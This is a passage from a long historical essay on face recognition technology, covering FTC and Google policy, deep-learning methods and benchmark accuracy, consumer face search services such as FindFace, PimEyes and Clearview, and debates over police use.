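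The recommendations were not binding. The FTC said that where they went beyond existing law, they were not a template for enforcement. In *FTC Weighs Face Recognition Technology*, the American Civil Liberties Union called them good guidelines but objected that the agency could act only if a company broke its own promises. It also thought the FTC had avoided the central question of what would happen to the anonymity people have in practice when they go out in public.

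The commissioners voted four to one to publish the report. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner J. Thomas Rosch*, Rosch (2012) said it went "too far, too soon". The law allowed the FTC to treat a practice as unfair only if it caused or was likely to cause substantial injury. Rosch saw no evidence that face recognition was advanced enough to do that, or that anyone had misused it or was about to. He thought companies might therefore pay for safeguards against something that would never happen, and he was confident that the FTC would act promptly if harm did appear.

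Rosch's dissent relied more on how capable the technology was than any other official response in these years did. The Carnegie Mellon results, which had been public for more than a year, showed that a stranger could identify some people from a photo, but not that anyone had done so to cause harm. Rosch was therefore right about the lack of recorded misuse. Whether that justified waiting depended on how fast a regulator could act once an app for identifying strangers had users and a large photo gallery.

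### Google's ban on face recognition for Glass

Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a camera and a small display, made the issue more pressing because wearers could take pictures discreetly. Google was selling it to selected testers for $1,500. In May 2013, eight members of Congress wrote to ask Google about Glass's effects on privacy. On 31 May, Google told developers that it would not approve face recognition apps for Glass "at this time". *Google nixes face-recognition features in Glass eyewear* (Chapman, 2013) reported that the company would not add the feature to its own products without "strong privacy protections".

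The ban covered voices as well as faces. It applied to any app that used the camera or microphone to immediately identify anyone other than the wearer, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google Irks Developers with Ruling on Facial-Recognition Apps*.

Google was therefore restricting a purpose, and its ban was broader than the FTC staff's proposal because it applied even when people consented. The developer Lance Nanek had built an app that recognised patients from a set of enrolled faces and showed a doctor their allergies and prescriptions. The ban stopped this app too, even though a clinic could have asked every patient for permission and a set that small would have produced few false matches. It also ruled out apps to help people with neurological disorders that make faces hard to recognise.

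Stephen Balaban, whose startup sold programming tools for Glass, considered face recognition a core feature of any wearable computer. He predicted that whichever device succeeded would have it, whether or not Google made that device.

Google had promised "strong privacy protections" in almost the same words two years earlier, when discussing Goggles. It did not define them either time, so nobody outside the company could tell what would have to change before it lifted the ban.

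## 2014 to 2018: neural networks cut the error rate twentyfold

In June 2014, a year after Google banned face recognition on Glass, NIST's *Performance of Facial Recognition Software Continues to Improve* described an app that could identify a stranger in a social media photo with one click, and called it "not quite ready for your smart phone". The agency had been testing software that companies submitted in October 2013. Four of the developers had also entered its 2010 test and had since cut their error rates by only 10% to 30%.

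Over the next few years, nearly the whole industry switched to deep neural networks, which learn how to turn a face into a template by training on large collections of labelled photos. When NIST repeated its 2013 test in 2018, the best system failed to place the right person near the top of its results about one-twentieth as often as the best system had in 2013. By a stricter measure, which matters more for automatic alerts, the best error rate had fallen only sixfold.

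### How a network learns to make templates

Older software measured features that engineers had chosen, such as patterns of light and dark in small patches of the picture, whereas a deep neural network learns its own features. It passes the pixels through many layers of simple arithmetic to produce a template. The arithmetic depends on millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start random, so the first templates are useless. To train the network, developers feed in labelled photos and compute a number, called the loss, that is high when the templates are bad. They change every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeat the process many thousands of times.

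A template is like a position on a map, except that it has 128 coordinates instead of two. Nobody can picture a space with that many dimensions, but distance works the same way in it. Training should move photos of the same person close together and photos of different people far apart.

Facebook's researchers took an indirect approach in *DeepFace* (Taigman, Yang and colleagues, 2014), using 4.4 million Facebook photos of 4,030 people, with 800 to 1,200 photos of each. People had labelled the faces, presumably by tagging them, and about 3% of such labels are wrong. The software located 67 points on each face, fitted them to a 3D model of an average head, and warped the picture so that the face looked straight ahead. The researchers then trained a nine-layer network with more than 120 million parameters to identify which of the 4,030 people the picture showed.

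After training the network, the researchers removed the final layer, which chose among the names, and used the output of the layer before it as the template. To tell 4,030 people apart, that layer had to produce similar outputs for different photos of the same person. It was useful because it also did this for people who were not in the training photos.

When the researchers used only a tenth of the training photos, the network misidentified 20.7% of the test photos, compared with 8.7% when they used all of them. Tagging had therefore given Facebook both a gallery to search and the data to train better software.

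Google's FaceNet trained the distances directly. Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, worked with triplets: a photo called the anchor, a second photo of the same person, and a photo of someone else. For each triplet they computed

loss = max(0, D(anchor, same person) − D(anchor, other person) + 0.2)

where D is the squared distance between two templates. FaceNet places every template on a sphere of radius 1, so D runs from 0 for identical templates to 4 for opposite ones. The 0.2 is a margin: the other person has to be further from the anchor than the same person is, by at least that much.

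Suppose two photos of Anna are 0.9 apart and a photo of Beth is 1.0 from the first. Anna's photos are already the closer pair, but only slightly, so the loss is 0.9 − 1.0 + 0.2 = 0.1. Training pulls Anna's photos together and pushes Beth's away. Once the distances are 0.7 and 1.1, the sum is −0.2, so the loss is zero and the triplet has no further effect.

Most triplets are like this second case because most people look nothing alike, so the difficulty is finding triplets the network can still learn from. A collection of 1,000 people with ten photos each yields about 900 million triplets. Schroff and colleagues took about 1,800 photos at a time and searched them for triplets like the first case, where the other person was further away but by less than the margin.

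They avoided always using the closest lookalikes. Some of those are really mislabelled photos, and too many hard cases early in training can make the network give every face the same template. (Both distances are then zero and each triplet costs 0.2, which is cheaper than getting a hard one badly wrong.)

Google had between 100 million and 200 million training photos of about 8 million people, but the benefit of extra photos tapered off. In a test with a smaller network, increasing the training set from 2.6 million photos to 26 million raised the share of same-person pairs it recognised from 76.3% to 85.1%, and another tenfold increase added only about one percentage point.

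A face template took up only 128 bytes. The smallest version of FaceNet needed 30 milliseconds per picture on a mobile phone. It recognised only 51.9% of same-person pairs at a false match rate (FMR) of 0.001, but Schroff and colleagues considered it accurate enough for grouping the faces in a photo collection, where errors mattered as little as they had in 2009.

### Margin losses and free software

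Triplets become unmanageable as a collection grows, since ten times as many people means about a hundred times as many triplets. *ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018) went back to classification, which DeepFace had used, but made the task harder. It gives each person in the training set a centre, which is a direction on the sphere, and compares every photo with the centres instead of with other photos.

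Ordinary classification counts a photo as correct once it lies closer to its own person's centre than to anyone else's. ArcFace adds a penalty of 0.5 radians, about 29 degrees, to the angle between the photo and its own centre before making that comparison. Suppose a photo lies 40 degrees from its own centre and 60 degrees from the next nearest. With the penalty, the 40 degrees count as 69, which is more than 60, so the photo still counts as wrong. If the other centre stays where it is, training has to bring the photo to within about 31 degrees of its own. Each person's photos end up in a tight cluster with empty space around it, which helps the software handle people who were not in the training set.

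SphereFace and CosFace, two slightly earlier methods, used similar margins. Deng and colleagues trained the same network on the same photos with different losses. On pairs of one frontal picture and one side view, ArcFace was right 95.6% of the time and the triplet loss 91.9%, so ArcFace cut errors by almost half.

ArcFace's public release may have mattered as much as its method. It included the code, the trained networks and a cleaned-up collection of 5.8 million photos of 85,000 people, and training had needed only four graphics processors. In 2014 the best results came from companies with huge private photo collections, but by 2018 a small team could download a network that outscored FaceNet on the field's most popular test.

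### A test too small to show the problem

That favourite test was *Labeled Faces in the Wild* (LFW), which Huang, Ramesh and colleagues (2007) built from 13,233 web photos, mostly of public figures. Software has to decide whether the two photos in each of 6,000 pairs show the same person, and half the pairs show different people. DeepFace scored 97.35%, just below the 97.53% that people achieved on the same cropped faces. FaceNet scored 99.63%.

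Taigman and colleagues opened their paper by noting that face recognition had far-reaching social implications, and that the gap between software and people "serves as a buffer from having to deal with these implications". They then reported that they had closed most of the gap. This reasoning treats the software's limited accuracy as what protects people's anonymity. If that is right, it matters a lot which kind of accuracy is measured, and LFW measured the wrong kind for judging how well people's anonymity was protected.

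FaceNet's score means about 22 mistakes in 6,000 pairs. Thirteen were misses (five of them mislabelled photos), which leaves about nine false matches among the 3,000 pairs of different people, a false match rate of roughly 0.3%. At the same threshold, a search of a million people would return about 3,000 false candidates.

An operator could raise the threshold, but then the system would miss more matches. On photos Google had held back from training, the same FaceNet network missed about 12% of same-person pairs at an FMR of 0.001, and an FMR that high would still produce about 1,000 false candidates per million people searched. LFW has only 3,000 pairs of different people, so the lowest nonzero FMR it can measure is one in 3,000, and it can't show how a system performs at much stricter settings. Automatic searches of 12 million people need an FMR nearer one in 12 billion.

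LFW also pairs different people at random, so most of those pairs are easy to tell apart. A search compares the probe with everyone in the gallery and picks out the stranger who looks most like it. On the test's home page, Huang and colleagues warn that it is "very difficult to extrapolate" from verification to searches, and that the set is too small to test a product thoroughly. It contains very few children and few pictures with poor light or extreme angles.

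Kemelmacher-Shlizerman, Seitz and colleagues (2015) tested searches directly in *The MegaFace Benchmark*. They collected a million Flickr photos of more than 690,000 people as distractors, faces that are never the right answer. They added one photo of a celebrity, searched with another photo of the same celebrity, and recorded how often the added photo came first. They repeated this for 80 celebrities with 50 photos each, and with different numbers of distractors.

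With ten distractors, which they considered equivalent to LFW, all the leading systems scored above 95%. With a million, those systems scored between about 35% and 75%, revealing differences that LFW had hidden. FaceNet found the right photo 70.5% of the time and a system from the Russian start-up NTechLab 73.3%, although NTechLab had trained its system on 18 million photos and Google had trained FaceNet on more than 500 million. A simple older method that scored 70% on LFW fell below 10%.

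Matching photos taken many years apart was harder still. On a second set of photos, showing 82 people at different ages, FaceNet scored 74.6% and NTechLab 52.7%, and no other system reached 30%.

Wrong labels in MegaFace caused part of the fall. Deng and colleagues later found many of them when they checked the dataset by hand. Their best network scored 81.0% on the original photos and 98.4% on the corrected ones, and CosFace improved by about as much. So the 2015 figures made the best systems look considerably worse than they were. MegaFace correctly showed that a small test hides large differences, but its wrong labels limited how high a system could score. It also did not include searches for people who were absent from the gallery.

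### Two rates of progress in NIST's 2018 test

NIST avoided several of these problems. It kept its photos secret from developers, used far more photos, and included searches for people who were not in the gallery. In 2018 it tested 127 algorithms, and Grother and colleagues exactly repeated the 2013 test, with the same gallery of 1.6 million people. The table gives the best miss rate in each year.

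| What counts as a miss | October 2013 | June 2018 | Improvement | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right person not in the top 20 | 2.9% | 0.15% | 19-fold | 13 months |
| Right person not ranked first | 4.1% | 0.23% | 18-fold | 13 months |
| Right person not returned when only one search in a thousand for absent people gives a false result | 9.7% | 1.6% | 6-fold | 22 months |

The halving time is how many months the miss rate would take to halve if it fell steadily. The two dates are 56 months apart. The first-rank miss rate fell by a factor of 17.8 (4.1 ÷ 0.23), or 4.16 halvings (2^4.16 = 17.8), so its halving time is about 13 months (56 ÷ 4.16). The miss rate on the strict measure fell by a factor of 6.06 (9.7 ÷ 1.6), or 2.6 halvings, so its halving time is about 22 months (56 ÷ 2.6).

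NIST (2018) announced that the software had become "20 times better", based on a fall in its failure rate from 4% to 0.2%, both rounded. That fairly describes the improvement in how well the software ranks candidates. The improvement was less than a third as large for automatic alerts raised without checking each one.

The two measures diverge because a true match has to meet a different standard in each. To be ranked first, the right person's photo only has to score higher than the other people's photos in that search. A blurred picture lowers the true match's score, but it tends to lower the lookalikes' scores too, so the right person can still rank first.

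Under the strict measure, the true match must also score above a threshold set so that only one in a thousand searches for people who aren't in the database returns a match. Each of those searches involves 1.6 million comparisons, so the true match has to score about as high as the closest lookalike in 1.6 billion comparisons, and a blurred photo may score too low.

Clerical errors may also have made the strict measure improve more slowly. Grother and colleagues suspected that a few people were in the old gallery under more than one identity. The resulting false positives raise the threshold for everybody, and better software cannot fix this.

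In percentage points, the strict measure improved more, by 8.1 points compared with 3.9. A developer, a regulator and a journalist could therefore each choose a different correct description and reach different conclusions about how fast the technology was improving.

Progress was uneven, and the gains came when developers replaced their methods. Some cut their misses as much as fivefold between February and June 2018. Earlier progress had been much slower. One developer in NIST's 2014 report reduced its error rate from 8.9% in 2010 to 6.4% in 2013, a pace at which errors take more than six years to halve. Extending that trend from the 2013 first-rank figure would have predicted a miss rate of about 2.5% in 2018, over ten times the actual rate. By 2018, at least 28 developers had beaten the best system of 2013, but in some tests the weakest algorithms missed more than half of the people they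 should have found.

### Why a bigger gallery hurt less than expected

Acquisti had warned in 2012 that a national gallery would contain many lookalikes. The number of false candidates does grow in proportion to the gallery, but NIST's 2014 results showed that misses, where the software fails to find the right person, grow much more slowly. When the gallery grew from 160,000 photos to 1.6 million, the miss rate rose by only about 20%. Grother said this slow growth was largely why face searches were useful in practice.

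Misses rise slowly as the gallery grows because a true match usually scores well above every stranger. Adding more strangers raises the score of the best lookalike a little, so only the weakest true matches lose first place. In 2018 the best algorithm failed to rank the right person first in 0.27% of searches of a gallery of 640,000 people, and in 0.45% of searches of a gallery of 12 million. Grother and colleagues found that misses grew roughly in proportion to N^b, where N is the number of people enrolled and b was 0.17 for that algorithm and 0.08 for one of its closest rivals.

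Nobody had tested whether these exponents held for the 800-fold jump from the Carnegie Mellon campus gallery to Acquisti's national one, but if they did, first-rank misses would rise by a factor of between 1.7 and 3.1. The jump from a campus to a country was therefore a much smaller obstacle than it had seemed for a user willing to look at the top few faces and decide whether one matched. But when the right person is absent, a larger gallery produces a more convincing lookalike, which makes that decision harder.

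Automatic alerts did not benefit in the same way. When false results were limited to one search in a thousand, the best system missed 10.7% of the people it should have found in the gallery of 12 million, compared with 1.6% in the gallery of 1.6 million. The larger gallery came from a different and mostly harder set of photos, so its size does not explain the whole difference. Grother and colleagues concluded that for at least 10% of the photos, those with poor quality or many years of ageing, software often found the right person but gave them a score no higher than a false match would get, so a human had to check. NIST's update, *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019), lowered the figure to at least 5%.

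Ageing had become much less of a problem for the best software. In a gallery of 3.1 million people, the Microsoft algorithm that was best at ranking missed 0.32% of those whose two photos were two years apart and 1.6% of those whose photos were 18 years apart. In the 2002 test, accuracy had dropped by about five percentage points for each year between photos. Ageing still caused many errors in weaker products, and one from Rank One missed 15.4% after 18 years.

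### Where accuracy stands in 2025 and 2026

By February 2023 the French company Idemia was finding 99.88% of people in NIST's gallery of 12 million, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*. It did so under a limit on false results. *FRVT 1:N Identification*, a summary of the test by Idemia's competitor Neurotechnology, gives the best miss rate as 0.12%, with false results in 0.3% of searches for people who weren't in the gallery.

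That figure is not comparable with the 10.7% of 2018, so the ninetyfold difference between them does not measure the improvement. The later test's limit on false results was three times looser. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021) explains that NIST had also removed side views, tattoos and faces printed on T-shirts from its test photos, which lowered everyone's miss rate. The real improvement was large, but it can't be calculated from these figures.

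Since then, progress on posed photos has slowed. At a NIST conference in April 2025, Klare (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Face Recognition*, used the agency's verification tables to compare the ten best algorithms of the previous three years with the ten best older ones. If the gap between the two groups represents about three years of progress, the halving times are very different for different kinds of photo:

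| Photos | Fall in error rate | Approximate halving time |
|---|---|---|
| Police mugshots | almost none | – |
| Border kiosk photos | 1.3-fold | 8 years |
| Visa photos against border photos | 1.5-fold | 5 years |
| Faces turned more than 45 degrees | over 3-fold | under 2 years |

Klare works for ROC, a company that sells face recognition, but anyone can check the comparison against NIST's public tables. The mugshot figures may have stopped improving because little is left to improve. Klare suspected that many of the remaining errors came from identical twins, unusable pictures or wrong labels. When all the best algorithms gave the same "wrong" answer, Klare asked whether the mistake was made by the software or by the people who labelled the photos.

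Errors were still falling in NIST's searches of large mugshot galleries, which require far fewer false matches per comparison. Klare therefore wanted NIST to run its verification tests at a false match rate of one in 10 million or one in 100 million, where the best systems would still differ.

The leaders have changed little in 2026. According to Biometric Update's *STCon edges in among established facial recognition accuracy leaders in NIST 1:N*, an algorithm QazSmartVision submitted at the end of 2024 still had the lowest miss rate in several categories early in the year. In August, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it ranked first in all of NIST's mugshot searches, including the one with 12 million people. The company also reported over 40% fewer errors on visa photos than with its 2025 entry, according to ID Tech Wire's *IDEMIA reports top placements in latest NIST face recognition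 tests* (2026), so there was still room to improve outside the mugshot set.

The software's progress is clearest with side views. Given a picture of someone in profile, several algorithms can now rank the right frontal photo first out of 1.6 million people about 95% of the time. In a demonstration for a set of slides, Grother added a personal portrait from 2004 to a gallery of 12 million other people and searched for it using 15 algorithms from around 2023. Photos with the head turned by 50 or 60 degrees, in sunglasses or in shadow all returned the portrait first, with a high score. The demonstration used only one person's face, but most software would have failed on such pictures in 2010.

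Mugshots taken in profile are still posed, however, unlike a photo of a stranger in a bar. Klare believed that errors on such uncontrolled photos were still falling exponentially, but in April 2025 NIST had no continuing test of them with which to confirm this.

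## 2016 to 2020: search engines that put names to strangers' faces

In February 2016 a Russian app called FindFace began letting anyone photograph a stranger and search for that person's profile on VK, a social network much like Facebook. By 2020 the Polish service PimEyes and the American service Clearview AI were searching faces collected from across the open web. Start-ups built all three services. Google and Facebook had software about as good as FindFace's, but neither had released such a search.

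### FindFace

The software came from NTechLab, the start-up that had narrowly beaten Google in one part of the MegaFace test. Turovsky (2016), in *The end of privacy*, found that the company had fewer than ten employees and four servers, three of them under the developers' desks. Its founder, Artem Kukharenko, had written an app that guessed a dog's breed from a photo. In January 2016 Maxim Perlin, who worked in advertising, proposed an app for the social network VK because outsiders could easily download its users' pictures. Perlin hired two developers and a manager, licensed the algorithm, and launched FindFace on 18 February as a dating app.

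Anyone could use it. The first 30 searches were free, 75 searches a month cost 149 rubles (about $2.50), and for 459 rubles a month users could hide their own profiles from other people's searches. Perlin counted 1.3 million downloads by the end of June.

VK had more than 200 million accounts, according to Techdirt's *Russia Provides Glimpse Of A Future* (2016). Turovsky puts the gallery at 3 million photos, which is probably a mistake, because that many photos would have covered at most 1.5% of the accounts, and Perlin said the app could identify about 70% of VK users.

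The 70% is the seller's own figure. The antivirus company Kaspersky tried the app on ten people and found nine of them using posed photos, according to ADMIN Magazine's *Russian FindFace App is a Privacy Nightmare*. With only ten people, that result is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 55% to 99%.

The harassment began within two months. In early April a photographer, Egor Tsvetkov, matched passengers on the St Petersburg subway with their VK pages to show how invasive the app was. Three days after the press covered the project, users of the anonymous forum Dvach started using FindFace to identify women who had appeared in pornography or on a prostitution website. Global Voices' *Facial Recognition Service Becomes a Weapon Against Russian Porn Actresses* (2016) describes how the forum users saved copies of the women's pages, in case the women deleted their accounts, and messaged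 the women's families and friends. VK banned the group organising this. Perlin said he could not prevent such use, but offered to help find the harassers.

Other people used the app to help victims. After a stranger identified a woman from a video secretly filmed in a Moscow café's toilet, one of her relatives spent about 30 hours using FindFace to look up the women in similar videos so that he could warn them. Residents of a building in St Petersburg used it to identify two arsonists from lift camera footage.

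FindFace's makers later sold their software to the authorities, and by 2020 it was analysing footage from Moscow's public cameras. Another service, FindClone, took over the consumer market. According to AlgorithmWatch's *War Crimes OSINT, Harassment, Doxxing Police and Protesters*, anyone who pays can use it to search VK for a face, although because of sanctions, customers now need a bank account in Russia or a country friendly to it.

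### PimEyes

Two Polish graduates, Łukasz Kowalczyk and Denis Tatina, started PimEyes as a hobby. In 2020 anyone could search it for free without registering, and a subscription of 16 to 23 euros a month added links to the pages where the pictures appeared. The founders said they had only about 350 subscribers.

Laufer and Meineck's *A Polish company is abolishing our anonymity* traced the gallery's growth from 100 million faces in 2018 to 500 million in 2019 and 900 million in April 2020. PimEyes' current home page, *Face Recognition Search Engine and Reverse Image Search*, advertises more than 10 billion images. These figures don't measure the number of people, because one image can contain several faces and one person can appear in many images.

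Laufer and Meineck also ran the best independent test of any of the three products. They took screenshots of all 94 members of the German parliament who spoke on one day, many of them half turned away from the camera, and shrank the faces to the size of stamps. PimEyes found other photos of the same person for 93 of the 94, and the whole batch took less than five minutes.

Politicians are easy targets, however, because so many photos of them are online. An anonymous reader commented under the article that they had tried PimEyes on a household of flatmates and it had returned only lookalikes. The test also included only people who were in the gallery, so it could not measure how often PimEyes returns a convincing lookalike for someone who isn't. The company claims 99.5% accuracy in one place on its home page and 98% in another, without explaining either number.

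PimEyes now tells customers that the service is for finding their own pictures. Its founders had earlier run a sister site, Catfished, with the slogan "Use face recognition to find out more about your crush". They removed that site after Laufer and Meineck asked about it. One man used PimEyes to find 61 illegally published nude photos of his wife. The service could help victims trace such pictures, but it could equally help stalkers. Hvistendahl reported in *Facial recognition search engine pulls up “potentially explicit” photos of kids* (2022) that the results included children. But British detectives also used the site to find a child abuser who had been in hiding for more than 27 years, according to Biometric Update's *Pimeyes’ new tool will be able to search billions of faces* (2025).

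The current director of PimEyes, Giorgi Gobronidze, told Biometric Update that the service does not use biometric matching and instead compares features of the photograph such as colour, contrast and focal length. This is hard to believe, because PimEyes found 93 politicians in other photographs taken with different cameras in different rooms. The company's home page also advertises "advanced face recognition technology".

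The service is still sold in Germany for 32.90 euros a month, despite an EU ban that seems to describe it exactly. Köver (2026), in *Ein Verbot, das niemand durchsetzt*, writes that the service has changed little at its core since 2020.

### Clearview AI

Hardly anyone outside law enforcement had heard of Clearview until the journalist Kashmir Hill exposed it in *The New York Times* in January 2020. It had been selling face searches to police forces since 2017, according to DW's *US police departments using 'dystopian' face recognition app* (2020). Clearview said the product was only for law enforcement, but the client list that hackers stole in February 2020 included Walmart and the National Basketball Association as well as 2,200 law enforcement agencies, Fortune (2020) reported. Free trials had brought in many of the private users.

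Clearview had about 3 billion images in 2020, 40 billion in 2023 and more than 70 billion in 2026. Police had run 2 million searches by 2024, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview facial recognition searches double, database reaches 50B images*. Ukraine has used Clearview to identify more than 230,000 Russian soldiers, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview AI tops 40 billion reference images in facial recognition database*, though that count includes any mistaken identifications. Lacsina's *This AI can search the web and piece together your life* describes a tool the company was testing in September 2026, which follows a match with a search for the person's address, employer and associates. The company was still contesting a British fine that October.

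Clearview AI told Canadian regulators that an independent panel had found its software 100% accurate. The American Civil Liberties Union, whose method the panel claimed to have followed, called the study "misleading". The regulators did not test the software themselves, and they wrote in *Joint investigation of Clearview AI, Inc* (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, 2021) that few researchers could test it, because it was proprietary.

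### From a web page to a list of faces

The Canadian investigation also gives the clearest account of how such a service works. A program called a crawler visits public web pages and saves every picture with a face in it, along with the page's address and title. A neural network turns each face into a list of numbers called a template (512 numbers in Clearview's case), and the software stores the templates in an index for fast searching. When a customer uploads a photo, the software finds the most similar templates and shows the matching pictures with links to the pages they came from.

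Clearview told the regulators that it held no names or addresses, and PimEyes argued that it identified nobody because it did not attach names to faces. This makes little difference to the person in the photo, because the results link to pages that may name them, such as a staff directory or a captioned newspaper article. Finding a name was even easier with FindFace, since every result was a VK profile.

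The user then decides whether any of the faces is the right one. Clearview compared its results to a police line-up and said it could not be responsible for a customer's mistake.

### Why a list can work when an alert cannot

If a search of 200 million profiles uses a match threshold with a false match rate of one in 10 million, an average of 20 strangers will score above the threshold. A system that automatically messaged everyone above it would be useless. To limit false results to one in a thousand searches for people who aren't among the profiles, the system would need a false match rate of about one in 200 billion.

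Someone looking at the same 20 faces can use the stranger's rough age and the city where they met, which the software doesn't have. If 5% of the network's members live in that city, checking the home town on each profile leaves about one false candidate on average. Other pictures on the profile may rule that one out too. A blurred photo also matters less here, because the right person only has to appear somewhere on the list.

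NTechLab sold its algorithm for both individual searches and live surveillance. In May 2016 the company agreed to test it on Moscow's network of more than 100,000 cameras, where the software would compare passers-by with a police database and alert a nearby officer to any close match. If the cameras captured 10 million faces a day, even one false alert per 100,000 faces would send officers after 100 innocent people daily. By contrast, a FindFace user ran one search at a time and could give up if none of the results looked right.

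The users' aims also reduced the accuracy they needed. A man looking for one particular woman would fail three times in ten at the success rate Perlin claimed. But the Dvach users had many pictures and did not need to identify any particular woman, so even a 10% success rate would have given them plenty of people to harass.

They also had little reason to worry about mistakes, since they lost nothing if they picked a lookalike and she and her family received the messages. Similar errors can reach official files. ID Tech Wire's *Clearview AI* describes a case in which some search results showed a different man and his family, and those pictures ended up linked to the wrong person in Homeland Security databases. The accuracy threshold for these services therefore depended on their users, who accepted much lower accuracy than the people they searched for would have wanted.

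### Whether falling error rates caused the change

The timing suggests that neural networks made FindFace possible. NTechLab moved into its office in May 2015, after Facebook and Google had shown how well neural networks could recognize faces, and FindFace appeared nine months later. On MegaFace, NTechLab's software had far outscored a simple older method. Companies had been selling better methods than that one, so the comparison exaggerates the gap between the old software and the new. But VK's gallery was about 200 times larger than MegaFace's, and it is hard to see how software from 2010 could have searched it well enough to attract many users.

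Better accuracy cannot explain which companies released a product, though, or whose faces it could find. Four cases help to separate the causes:

| Case | Accurate enough for a large network | Access to named photos | Willing to release | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2015–16 | Yes | Yes | No | Internal app only |
| Google, 2015–16 | Yes | Yes, on the public web | No | No product |
| FindFace on VK, 2016 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1.3 million downloads |
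| FindFace on Facebook, 2016 | Probably | No | Yes | No product |

FindFace wanted to search several social networks with the same algorithm, but Perlin told Turovsky that it could not add Facebook or Instagram because they prohibited outside developers from extracting images. Frankle (2016) concluded in *How Russia's New Facial Recognition App Could End Anonymity* that the app's real innovation was its database. Facebook ran similar searches every day, but only among a user's friends, and it cut off anyone who tried to download too many profiles too quickly. The database did distinguish FindFace from Facebook, although software this good was also only about two years old.

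VK's photos may also have suited the software. Anton Konushin, who had taught Kukharenko at Moscow State University, explained that a neural network works best on pictures like the ones it was trained on, so one trained on VK photos would do badly on camera footage until its developers retrained it. A high success rate within one social network therefore does not show that the software would have worked as well elsewhere.

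Clearview then collected pictures from Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and Twitter anyway. It said it took only publicly visible pictures, and when the platforms sent letters telling it to stop, it claimed a constitutional right to copy public information. Access to photos therefore depended partly on whether a company was willing to ignore the platforms' rules. Facebook's rules and download limits had kept FindFace out, but they did not stop Clearview.

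**Computing.** NTechLab's servers cost a few million rubles each, or tens of thousands of dollars. Kukharenko said each face needed about 80 numbers. At four bytes per number, templates for 200 million people would take 64 gigabytes, which fits in one server's memory. Clearview's 3 billion templates would have needed about 6 terabytes, or a few ordinary hard disks.

Searching had also become much faster. In 2012 Acquisti estimated that searching the whole US population would take more than four hours. In 2020 Laufer and Meineck waited four and a half seconds for PimEyes to search a gallery about three times as large. Some of that speed must have come from more hardware and some from indexing. Low costs let a hobby project do what had once required a large company. But large companies could always afford it, so cost doesn't explain why they did not do it first.

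The DeepFace and FaceNet papers gave enough detail for other engineers to build something similar. Kukharenko would not discuss NTechLab's design, so whether it borrowed from either is unknown. Once ArcFace was free to download, newcomers had little need to know how NTechLab had built its system.

Facebook is the best test of **willingness** because it had everything else: the software, the photos, the names and the money. Between 2015 and 2016, its employees built an app that recognised people through a phone's camera in three to five seconds and displayed their Facebook names and profile pictures. Business Insider's *Facebook built a facial recognition app that let employees identify people* quotes two sources. One said Facebook had shown the app at a company meeting in late 2015 as an example of future innovations. The other said an early version could name anyone Facebook had enough data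 on, until the company restricted it to the user's friends.

Facebook denied that the app could ever identify strangers from outside the company, saying it recognised only employees and those of their friends who had turned on face recognition. Vice's *Here's What Facebook's Internal Facial Recognition App Looked Like* published screenshots in which the words "You are friends" appear over a recognised face. The screenshots fit both Facebook's account and the second source's description of the later version, so they don't settle the dispute.

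Even if Facebook's account is correct, little technical work remained before the app could identify strangers, since Facebook only had to expand the set of faces it searched from friends to all members. Searching all members would have returned more lookalikes, but FindFace's users were tolerating those on VK at the same time. Facebook said it had never intended to release the app.

Searching a whole social network therefore required lower error rates, but by 2015 several companies had reached the necessary accuracy. Most of them lacked either a large collection of named photos or the willingness to let strangers search it. After that, these products changed mainly in the size of their galleries. PimEyes looks much as it did in 2020, but the number of pictures it advertises is more than ten times the number of faces it claimed then.

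### What Google's and Facebook's restraint achieved

FindFace launched four years and nine months after Google said it had built a face search and withheld it. Google's decision delayed this kind of search by at most that long, and probably by much less, because for most of that time nobody else had software that could search a large network well. Once rivals had such software, Google's decision did not stop them from offering it. In the spring of 2016, Frankle predicted that a start-up "with fewer ethical inhibitions" might soon search the whole internet for faces, and Clearview was selling to police the following year.

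Restraint did more to limit how many people used face search. Google could have offered it to most of the world's internet users at once, whereas PimEyes had a few hundred subscribers four years after FindFace's launch and now claims about 500,000 users. In 2020, a stranger in a bar could have looked someone up, but only after hearing of an obscure Polish website. That was hardly an obstacle for someone who already had a reason to search, such as a stalker or a detective.

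Facebook also protected its users' photos for a while by limiting copying as well as declining to offer a face search. Both companies still published the methods that made accurate face search possible, but they declined to sell it and left the market to firms with less to lose. People who find PimEyes too expensive can now try FaceCheck.ID's *Reverse Image Search*, which is advertised as a way to "Find People Online by Photo".

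## 2018 to 2026: police use and the dispute over whether accuracy is the right test

Police were searching mugshots and driving licence photos long before Clearview let them search photos from the web. By 2020 at least a quarter of US state and local police departments could run such searches, on their own systems or another agency's. Better software made the searches more useful and led police to try face recognition on live cameras again, years after the trials in Tampa and at Boston's airport had failed.

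Critics raised two objections that people often confuse. One is that the software makes too many mistakes, so police stop or arrest innocent people. The other, about surveillance, is that the software would be dangerous even if it never made a mistake. Improving the algorithms can address the first objection but may strengthen the second.

### The case against accurate face recognition

Hartzog and Selinger set out the surveillance objection in *Facial Recognition Is the Perfect Tool for Oppression* (2018). Selinger and Hartzog then argued in *The Case for Banning Law Enforcement from Using Facial Recognition Technology* (2020) that perfect accuracy might make things worse, because officials would find the tool irresistible and use it more.

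Their argument starts from how easily police can collect faces. A camera can photograph a whole crowd from a distance without anyone noticing, which is impossible with fingerprints, and people who cover their faces attract suspicion. The FBI could search about 640 million photos at the time, compared with 145 million fingerprint records. Even if every match is correct, some people will stay away from protests or places of worship if officials can identify anyone in a crowd, and officials can use minor offences as a pretext for pursuing journalists and whistleblowers.

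Hartzog adds in *Normalizing Facial Recognition Technology and The End of Obscurity* that even harmless uses get people accustomed to the technology, which would make photo tagging part of the problem.

Selinger and Hartzog conclude that only a ban is enough, which depends on a prediction that legal limits would fail. They have some evidence of misuse, since police reportedly used face recognition to find and arrest people protesting over the death of Freddie Gray, a Black man who died after his arrest in Baltimore. But one case doesn't show that a warrant requirement, or a rule limiting searches to serious crimes, would fail.

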